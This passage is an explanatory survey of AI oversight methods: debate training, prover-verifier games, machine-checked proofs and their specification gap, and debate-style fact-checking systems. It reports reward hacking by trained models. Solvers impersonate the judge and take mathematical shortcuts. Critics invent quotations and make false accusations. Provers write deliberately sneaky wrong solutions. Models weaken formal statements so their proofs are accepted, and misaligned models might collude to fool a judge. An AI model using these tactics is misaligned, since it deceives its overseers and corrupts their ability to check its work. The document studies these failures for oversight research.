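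Suppose a judge tends to accept any solution that contains the words "the judge has checked this". Ordinary models almost never write that, so testing the judge on ordinary answers would not reveal the weakness. But if the words appear once in training and earn a high score, the model will use them more often. They also work on every question, whereas a technique for solving equations works only on some. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a very similar result. When the model was trained on a judge's verdicts without an opponent, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic by 30% of the way through training.

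Experiments with untrained debaters cannot show whether an opponent prevents this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic helps when it classifies answers better than the judge does, but the paper did not cover training.

### Early training on stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. An attempt the year before had produced no significant improvement. In the 2024 study, the researchers used questions about stories that the judge could not read, and assigned each debater an answer to defend. At each turn, the model (Llama3-8B) wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one, and trained the model to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's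 answer.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. The ordinary version agreed too readily, siding with a lone consultant 72% of the time even though consultants were right only half the time.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants in the same way made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first.

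Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases when it instead read speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Single-turn debates, which allowed no reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. The judge benefited mainly from having more evidence and seeing both sides together, so this experiment has the same limits as the other story debates.

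### A solver, a critic and eight votes

In 2026, Kenton and a team at Google DeepMind tested debate training on problems that are hard because of the reasoning they require. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the held-out test questions on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might surpass the older one that supervises it.

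The team compared three ways of rewarding a solution. In the simplest, the judge read the solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In debate, the judge also read a short critique. The same model wrote both the solution and the critique, under different instructions, and could reason privately before writing the text the judge saw. In the third, a program checked the final answer against an answer key, which showed how much the model could learn from perfect scoring. The other two methods used the key only to measure results.

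The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If the solver won six votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. A critique that turned two of those six votes would leave each side with 0.5. Both sides also lost points for faulty formatting, and the critic lost points for exceeding a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.

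Nothing in this formula depends directly on whether the solution is right. Truth affects the reward only through the judge's votes.

### Measuring the judge during training

To detect reward hacking, the DeepMind team tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key. Because a judge that accepts almost everything can have misleadingly high accuracy, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the numbers of right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

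MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is correct, and 0 means that the verdicts have no correlation with the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.58. If the solver then learns to make its wrong solutions more convincing, the judge might accept 73 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Its MCC would halve to 0.29, even though the share of solutions it accepts would rise from 80% to 93%, which could look like progress. The MCC also falls if a critic talks the judge into rejecting right solutions, so it can reveal hacking by either side.

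In training without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell, and the solver's accuracy rose and then declined. The solver impersonated the judge, adopted an authoritative tone, took shortcuts in its mathematics and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer.

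| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge with a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The unrounded peaks were 72.63 with the judge alone, 74.74 with debate and 77.30 with the answer key. Debate therefore closed 2.11 points of the 4.67-point gap between the judge alone and the answer key, or about 45%. This percentage is uncertain because it comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key. If debate's peak had been one point lower, the share would have been 24%. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

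The difference between the peaks probably understates the practical benefit of debate, because the team needed the answer key to find each peak. A developer without one would see the reward still rising and could easily train the solver well past its best point. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the team had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and partly because only half the training examples taught the model to solve problems.

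Two simpler remedies failed. Having the judge pick the better of two solutions sped up the hacking. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and sped up the later decline.

Training also brought the solver to a similar peak accuracy when the team told it to give wrong answers. At first the solver followed this instruction, and it sometimes revealed the instruction to the judge by mistake. The team calls this a relatively mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be much harder to correct.

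### Critics that mislead the judge

Debate produced these results only after the team restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won almost every question by exploiting the judge's preference for long responses. The solver's accuracy collapsed. The team now thinks debate training probably leads to this kind of judge hacking, which theorists had predicted, unless something restrains the players.

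The reward formula helps explain why. Suppose a solution is right and the judge would vote for it seven times out of eight. A critic that accepts this outcome receives a reward of 0.125. If it changes two of the eight votes with a false objection, it receives 0.375. The critic also moves second, so it can fit its objection to the solution, while the solver must write a solution that will survive any objection.

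Even with a word limit, the critic learned to object to almost everything. Its usual instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end. Some objections were to real gaps in the mathematics. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and these won a few votes but seldom a majority. The team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes critiques in which the critic used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict against the solver because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

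The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the team rewarded it for that alone, so its ability was not the main obstacle. It improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. Noisy rewards may also be one reason the much smaller models that Guan and Hou trained learned so little.

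Word limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words. The judge may then accept a wrong solution, and training will reward it. The limits also did not fully solve the problem. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy held up.

The critic's tactics became cruder when the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge. But the replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

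The developers can tolerate much of this because they plan to keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. But a critic trained this way would be a poor choice for auditing a single decision, where the critique is the useful part. A doctor who asked it about a correct dose would probably get an objection anyway, and would have to work out whether the objection was valid.

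### Conflicting results

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its findings with those of a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues. They too found that debate training made the solver more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training.

The DeepMind team attributes the difference to the set-up. Wells and colleagues used a less capable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an easier set of competition problems called MATH. Before training, their model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions. The DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its written reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

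Easy problems might encourage judge hacking because they leave the critic few real errors to find. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most five times, so most of its possible gains come from misleading the judge. Still, the two experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions, since accuracy rose in both and the critic tried to mislead the judge in both. The DeepMind team kept its judge reliable with a word limit, which it added after training failed without one.

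Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this using best-of-N, a substitute for training that takes less compute. It generates many answers and selects those the judge scores highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. When the judge scored solutions to programming problems without a critic, stricter selection raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

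The DeepMind team, by contrast, considers it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. In its preliminary runs, critics that did not learn during training gave results similar to or worse than the judge alone. Different methods may explain the disagreement. Best-of-N selects among answers to one question at a time, so it can't gradually develop a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic might be adequate under that milder pressure but fail against a solver that keeps adapting. Arcadia Alignment's main experiment also had only 28 questions, and the group does not regard its result as conclusive.

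### Training solutions to be easy to check

In these experiments, the judge kept making the same mistakes because it never learned from them. An earlier method, the prover-verifier game, retrains the judge in every round. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues developed a version at OpenAI, described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), after finding that rewarding a model only for correct final answers in school mathematics made its solutions harder to check. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

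The game involves a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, using an answer key. Its training examples include the prover's solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

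A trick that fools the verifier in one round therefore becomes training material for the next. In one example, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly put Shawna's age at 9 but claimed that 9 × 5 = 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and concluded that the father was 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so checking only the multiplications would not have caught the error.

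After training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as before. But the prover's accuracy had improved only about half as much as it did with rewards for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. The results also depended on the relative size of the two models. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing resources, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

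In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) largely avoided this tax by training one model only to find correct answers and another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The first model was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation is also a new argument for the answer, so an auditor could not treat it as a record of how the first model found that answer.

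### Tasks without an answer key

Both versions of the prover-verifier game need an answer key for training. Debate doesn't, and it is mainly meant for training models on tasks that have no key, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. But researchers still have to test it on tasks with known answers.

Those answers also influence how researchers design the training. The DeepMind team knew unlimited critiques were harmful because it could see the solver's accuracy collapse. Without an answer key, it would have seen only that the critic was winning almost every round, which could equally have meant that the solutions were full of errors. A developer training a model to recommend doses for sepsis would have to choose the word limit, the number of turns and the judge's instructions without knowing which choices worked, or copy the settings used for mathematics and hope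 they suited the task.

The DeepMind team suggests using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the answer key. That could expose tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not tricks that fool both. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which played no part in training, judge their trained models. Win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They suggest that the debaters had learned arguments that were informative in general, and the consultants' lower correlation supports this. But two judges with the same weakness would also agree closely, and an answer key is the surest way to check whether that explains the result.

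Mathematics probably also favours the honest side, because a critic can point to a false line and the judge can recalculate it. If the question is whether a summary is fair or a treatment plan is reasonable, there may be no such line, and a plausible objection can be as persuasive as a sound one. The critic in the DeepMind experiment won some votes by quibbling over the wording of mathematics problems, and medical and legal questions are usually worded far less precisely.

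Checking answers against an answer key also does not show whether the reasoning is sound. The DeepMind judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so training could reward a solution that reached the right answer through a faulty argument. If the critic exposed a real flaw, the judge still had to work out the correct answer to determine whether the flaw had changed the result. The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the solver's arguments, which are what an auditor examines, became more trustworthy.

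Debate training also assumes that both models are trying to win. In its post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team acknowledges that models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The team hopes to avoid this by starting with models that do not yet collude and rewarding them for opposing each other. It has not tested the method on models that have already learned to deceive.

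## What machine-checked proofs and tests establish

During debate training, critics swayed the judge with capital letters and false accusations. Neither tactic would work on a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes formal proofs as mathematical statements and their proofs, written in a language that a program can read. Lean and Rocq are widely used checkers.

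### A five-line proof

Suppose these are the rules for adding whole numbers, where next(b) means the number after b:

- **Rule A:** a + 0 = a.
- **Rule B:** a + next(b) = next(a + b).
- **Induction:** if a statement is true for 0, and its truth for any number k guarantees its truth for next(k), it is true for every whole number.

The statement to prove is that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. It looks obvious, but rule A only covers a zero on the right of the plus sign. The proof takes five lines:

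1. 0 + 0 = 0, by rule A with a = 0.
2. Suppose that 0 + k = k for some number k.
3. 0 + next(k) = next(0 + k), by rule B with a = 0 and b = k.
4. 0 + next(k) = next(k), because line 2 allows k to replace 0 + k in line 3.
5. 0 + n = n for every n, by induction from lines 1 and 4.

A program can check this proof by comparing symbols. For line 1, it puts a = 0 into rule A and checks that the result matches the line. If the line claimed that 0 + 0 = next(0), the two would not match and the program would reject the proof. The five lines cover every whole number, whereas a test could cover only examples such as 0 + 7.

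Lean works much the same way, with a more general set of rules. It expands what the author writes into a fully explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. Because the kernel checks every step, it doesn't need an opponent to pick out the one step to check, as the judge does in cross-examination. It also makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers formal proofs one of the best uses for language models because if a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

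Lean lets users add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, so an author could still "prove" anything by adding it as an axiom. Anyone relying on a formal proof therefore has to check its axioms and the exact statement it proves, but doesn't have to follow the proof itself.

### Theorems that AI systems proved in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic published a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator (a rule for moving the points of a space in a linear way) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero point, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. The five-page proof passed a machine check, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026).

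Outsiders then repeated the check. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes running the formal proof through three checkers written in different programming languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to affect the others. All three accepted the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms. When the auditors removed one of those axioms from the permitted list, the checker they were testing correctly rejected the proof.

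The auditors also had to check that the formal statement was the right one. Mathematicians had found operators like this in the 1980s on Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces, so a proof about Banach spaces would have been valid but not new. The auditors traced the definitions and confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the requirement that the smaller part be closed. The claim is false without it, and Lean rejected the altered version.

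Two preprints from 2023 contain supposed proofs that no such operator exists. Claude's counterexample means that both proofs have an error, but it doesn't show where.

Mathematicians checked other AI-found results of 2026 in different ways. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant computed from a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A mathematician can confirm a counterexample with algebra, and without a long argument, by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place.

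Claude also worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where certain zeros of the zeta function lie, which has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. It failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven lower bound on the share of these zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the argument and wrote a concise version for experts, and Claude supplied a formal proof.

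In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis itself. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they published about 17.4 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the files, and two independent checkers accepted the proof. He then combined it with a separate formalisation showing that the hypothesis is equivalent to two inequalities about the divisors of whole numbers, and the checkers accepted those too. The inequalities give people another way to test whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis. Alpöge acknowledged that he still needed to understand parts of the mathematics better, so the proof established that the hypothesis was true before he could fully explain why.

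A formal proof can also replace months of checking by experts. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. In 2026, Claude translated a later version of the proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic. A program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics.

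### Verified software

People can also write formal proofs about programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total as about 180 million lines of proof.

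The saving looks larger than it is because the two projects proved very different things. The seL4 proof establishes that the code always behaves as its specification requires. For most of the 123 libraries, Claude proved only that certain programs don't crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also point out in *The proof is in the spec* that experts spent years on seL4's specification. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of that work by turning existing tests into specifications.

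Those tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Each test program passes an input to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that, for any input under 64 MB, these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of stored data) or a failed assertion (a check the developers wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all.

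The guarantee has several limits:

- It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. Most laptops and phones use other types, and compiling the same library for them produces a different program.
- The program must run in a single thread, with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory. Many real applications run several threads and load libraries as they go.
- The processor and the Linux operating system in the proof are mathematical models, so a faulty chip could still cause a crash.
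- The proof covers only the parts of the library that the test program uses.
- Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries first, and the guarantee doesn't extend to unrepaired copies already in use.

Even within these limits, the program can give a wrong answer. Suppose a hospital's dosing software uses a library that reads 0.5 as 5. The software would exit normally, satisfying the theorem, but recommend ten times the intended dose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for.

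A stronger specification can rule out such errors. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format. But every proof depends on software it doesn't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a verified program written in Lean. The runs revealed no memory errors in the application code, but they revealed two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover, including one in the support code that Lean programs need to run.

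### The specification gap

A computer can check each step of a formal proof, which leaves people to check what the proof establishes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project in which AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total, but a mistake in them could make the proof worthless.

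The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement means and what people intended it to mean. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. An AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. But the system declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A checker would be correct to accept the proof, but a reader who saw only "verified" would believe that the answer was 51.

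Cornish and colleagues found silent changes like this in all the specially trained translation models they tested. The problem was worst in the models that were best at translating true statements. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

Benchmark specifications can also be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, which tests whether AI systems can write programs and prove them correct, and judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 problems. A model could prove that its program meets one of those specifications and still have written the wrong program.

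With software, the formal model of the code can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to model how a database called Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it wrote essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. This formal model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the code.

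One way to catch errors in a formal model is to test it against the original program before proving anything about it. For *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. They compared each translation with the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent had to approve the work. This catches many mistranslations, but confidence in the proof then depends partly on ordinary testing.

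People can also overstate a sound theorem when they describe it. In 2026, Anthropic published machine-checked papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) objects to news coverage that treated the papers as a threat to that encryption. A method that becomes faster as problems grow without limit may not help break the encryption in use.

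An AI system under pressure to produce accepted proofs may widen the gap itself by weakening the statement it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus point out that this can be easier than finding the bug that makes the original statement unprovable. It is a form of reward hacking that exploits the specification instead of a judge's preferences.

### Tests and AI graders

Most programs have tests but no proof. In the most common kind of test, as Anthropic describes it, a developer writes one example and compares the program's output with the expected output. A program that passes may still fail on an input nobody thought to try.

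Software can contain serious bugs even after years of heavy testing. While working on the 123 libraries, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The CPython project had covered about 16% of the program by November 2026 and had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. These counts don't measure how often tests pass faulty programs.

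Tests can also miss bugs, which makes them an imperfect ground truth for research. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. A judge that rejected a program for a real bug the tests had missed would have been scored as wrong.

An AI grader can assess arguments that haven't been translated from ordinary language into Lean, but it makes far more mistakes than a proof checker. The debaters in that experiment misclassified 9% to 24% of answers when they acted as graders. In a 2026 study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty formal specifications.

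Such error rates become more dangerous when a model can keep trying. If a grader accepts a quarter of faulty proofs and its mistakes are independent, a model that submits ten different faulty proofs will get at least one accepted about 94% of the time. A proof checker would reject all ten. Training on the grader's verdicts makes the problem worse, as Google DeepMind's runs without a critic showed.

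### Diagnoses, sentences and loans

Before a proof checker could verify a diagnosis, someone would have to state formally what makes the diagnosis correct. For sepsis, this would mean defining infection, organ failure and the causal link between them in terms of data the hospital holds. Organ failure can be defined this way because doctors score it by adding points for measurements such as blood pressure and platelet count, and a checker could confirm that a program adds the points correctly. The data may not show whether an infection caused the failure, however. A hospital could define sepsis as a high score plus a positive blood culture and prove that its software applied that definition. But some patients with sepsis have negative cultures, and the software would miss them even though the proof was valid.

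Some parts of criminal sentencing are easy to formalise, such as the maximum term for an offence or the number of days to subtract for time already spent in custody. But a judge may also have to decide what sentence is proportionate, and experienced judges can disagree about that even with the same facts. Sosso and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in programming tasks, where the method for scoring specifications broke down when two specifications expressed different but defensible readings of the same task. A proof checker can't choose between such readings, although a legislature could choose one and write it into law.

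A lender's eligibility rules look more promising for machine checking. A rule might require applicants to be at least 18 and earn three times the monthly repayment. Once somebody has decided whether earnings include overtime, a checker can confirm that the software applies this rule to every possible applicant. But no proof from today's records can settle whether an applicant will repay. Fairness is also hard to define as a rule. A lender could prove that its software never reads an applicant's ethnicity, but the software might still use postcodes that closely correlate with ethnicity.

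Dose arithmetic is one of the best uses for a formal proof in medicine. Suppose a doctor orders 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, per kilogram per minute for a patient weighing 80 kg. The patient needs 480 micrograms an hour, so if the syringe holds 4 milligrams in 50 ml, the pump must run at 6 ml an hour. A proof checker could confirm that the software calculates the rate correctly for every weight from 30 to 250 kg and never exceeds the hospital's maximum. The proof would take the ordered dose and the recorded weight as given. If the nurse had entered another patient's weight, the software would calculate the wrong dose even though its arithmetic was correct.

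## What citations, argument maps and visible reasoning reveal

A proof checker can confirm that a pump rate follows from the ordered dose, but not that the dose was a good choice. The reasons for the dose come from clinical studies and judgments about the patient, which nobody has formalized in a proof language such as Lean. To assess that choice, an auditor has to work from records in ordinary language: the sources an answer cites, the arguments for and against it, and the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

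### Checking claims against their sources

Suppose an AI system writes that a drug reduces deaths from sepsis in adults and is safe for patients with kidney disease, and cites a trial. An auditor, or a second AI system, can check this in three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that can be true or false separately. Here there are two, one about deaths and one about kidney disease.
2. Retrieve the evidence. This means finding the cited trial and searching for other studies that bear on each claim.
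3. Test whether the evidence supports each claim. If the trial found fewer deaths but excluded patients with kidney disease, it supports only the first.

An error at any step can make the result wrong. If the split drops the words "in adults" from a claim, a trial in children may seem to support it. A search can miss the one study that contradicts the claim. Invented citations, like those in some court filings, are the easiest failure to catch, because a search for the source finds nothing. The third step, judging whether a passage supports the claim, is harder, since a passage on the right subject can look like support when it isn't. The quotation software in the story debates confirmed only that the words appeared in the story, and the judge had to decide what they proved.

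Small error rates add up. If each of the three steps goes right 95% of the time and failures are independent, all three go right about 86% of the time. An answer with ten claims, each needing all three steps, has about a 21% chance of containing no mistakes.

### A courtroom for claims

PROCLAIM, which Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) describe in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate*, runs these steps as a trial. One model splits a claim about COVID-19 into premises. The system then searches a collection of research abstracts for each premise, and separately for evidence on each side. It scores every item from 0 to 1 for relevance and credibility, and multiplies the two scores. It admits items that score above 0.5, discards those at or below 0.1, and marks the rest as disputed. For example, a very relevant study (0.9) of middling credibility (0.5) scores 0.45, so the system marks it as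 disputed.

A plaintiff then argues for the claim and a defence counsel argues against it. In each round, each side names a gap in its evidence and searches again. Either can ask for an expert witness, a model playing a specialist invented for the case. Both sides criticise their own performance, and a separate critic scores them. After at most ten rounds, they swap sides and repeat the whole debate. Three judges, each a different model, read everything and vote.

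The table gives the share of correct verdicts on 120 claims.

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5-mini, with retrieved evidence | 85.8% |
| PROCLAIM | 81.7% |
| One call to DeepSeek-v3.2, with retrieved evidence | 80.0% |
| PROCLAIM with one judge | 78.3% |
| PROCLAIM without the swap of sides | 77.5% |
| PROCLAIM without repeated searches | 74.2% |
| Ordinary debate with one judge | 71.7% |

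PROCLAIM scored ten points higher than an ordinary debate, but that debate had far less evidence to work with. A single call to GPT-5-mini, the model that played the plaintiff, got about five more claims right than PROCLAIM's whole court. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to expect better verdicts from the court. The court also used about 211,000 tokens per claim, 11 times as many as the ordinary debate. Its results varied a lot between runs, which scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. The 81.7% in the table is the score from a majority vote across the three runs.

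Chowdhury and colleagues score only the final verdict, not each step, so their results show only roughly where errors arise. Removing the repeated searches raised the share of wrong verdicts from 18.3% to 25.8%, although that version also limited each debate to three rounds. In the lowest-scoring run, the split produced slanted premises, which led to slanted searches, and the panel missed more of the false claims. The judges agreed with one another about as much as usual, so their votes would not have alerted an auditor. On other material, PROCLAIM was wrong about 28% of 100 health claims and about 22% of 60 claims checked against Wikipedia.

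Agreement among the judges is not always a reliable sign that they are right. It was the best predictor of a correct verdict in the full system, but without the repeated searches, the judges agreed more often and were right less often. Judges may agree only because they have all read the same incomplete evidence.

An auditor would also have to check how the verdict was reached. The judges can rule that the evidence is inconclusive, but the scoring counts this as "supported", by analogy with a defendant who is innocent until proven guilty. That worked tolerably on a test where every claim had a definite answer. In a hospital, the same rule would count a drug as safe because nobody had found enough evidence that it was harmful. An auditor can look up an abstract, but the expert witness is a model playing a specialist, and its testimony may have no source to check.

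Chowdhury and colleagues describe PROCLAIM as auditable. Their main results cover accuracy, agreement and cost, but not whether people catch more wrong verdicts with the transcript than with GPT-5-mini's answer and its evidence. The most relevant finding is that the debaters' scores for their own performance tended to fluctuate more between rounds when the verdict was wrong. These fluctuations might help an auditor choose which cases to examine first, but they wouldn't show where the error was.

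### Argument trees and advocates

It can be hard to tell which exchange in a 20-round transcript decided the verdict. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that replaces the transcript with a tree. A model writes arguments that support or attack the claim, and can add a further layer that supports or attacks those arguments. A judge model gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1. It also compares each supporting argument with each attacking one and picks the more persuasive. The system averages each argument's strength with its score in these comparisons, then uses a fixed formula to turn the results into a score for the claim. A claim that scores above 0.5 counts as true.

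Take the simplest tree, with one argument on each side. Suppose the claim starts at 0.5 and both arguments have a strength of 0.6. If the judge prefers the supporting argument, that argument gets a contest score of 1 and its rival gets 0, so their averages become 0.8 and 0.3. The supporting side is ahead by 0.5, and the formula moves the claim that fraction of the way from 0.5 to 1:

0.5 + (0.8 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

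The system therefore labels the claim true. An auditor can redo this calculation. If she finds the supporting argument false, she can set its strength to 0, and the claim's strength falls to 0.35. This makes the tree easier to contest than most explanations, because the verdict is calculated from the numbers in it.

The claim would have scored 0.25 if the judge had preferred the attacking argument, so the verdict depends on which of two arguments a model judged more persuasive. The tree doesn't explain that preference. The arguments also come from the model's memory and cite no evidence. Wadhwa and colleagues leave adding evidence to future work.

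The tree also made the answers less accurate with Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested. Half the claims in each test were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Medical exam claims | General reasoning | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 76.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Write reasoning, then answer | 74.3% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Tree, one argument per side | 69.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% |
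| Tree with a second layer | 56.0% | 58.2% | 63.0% |

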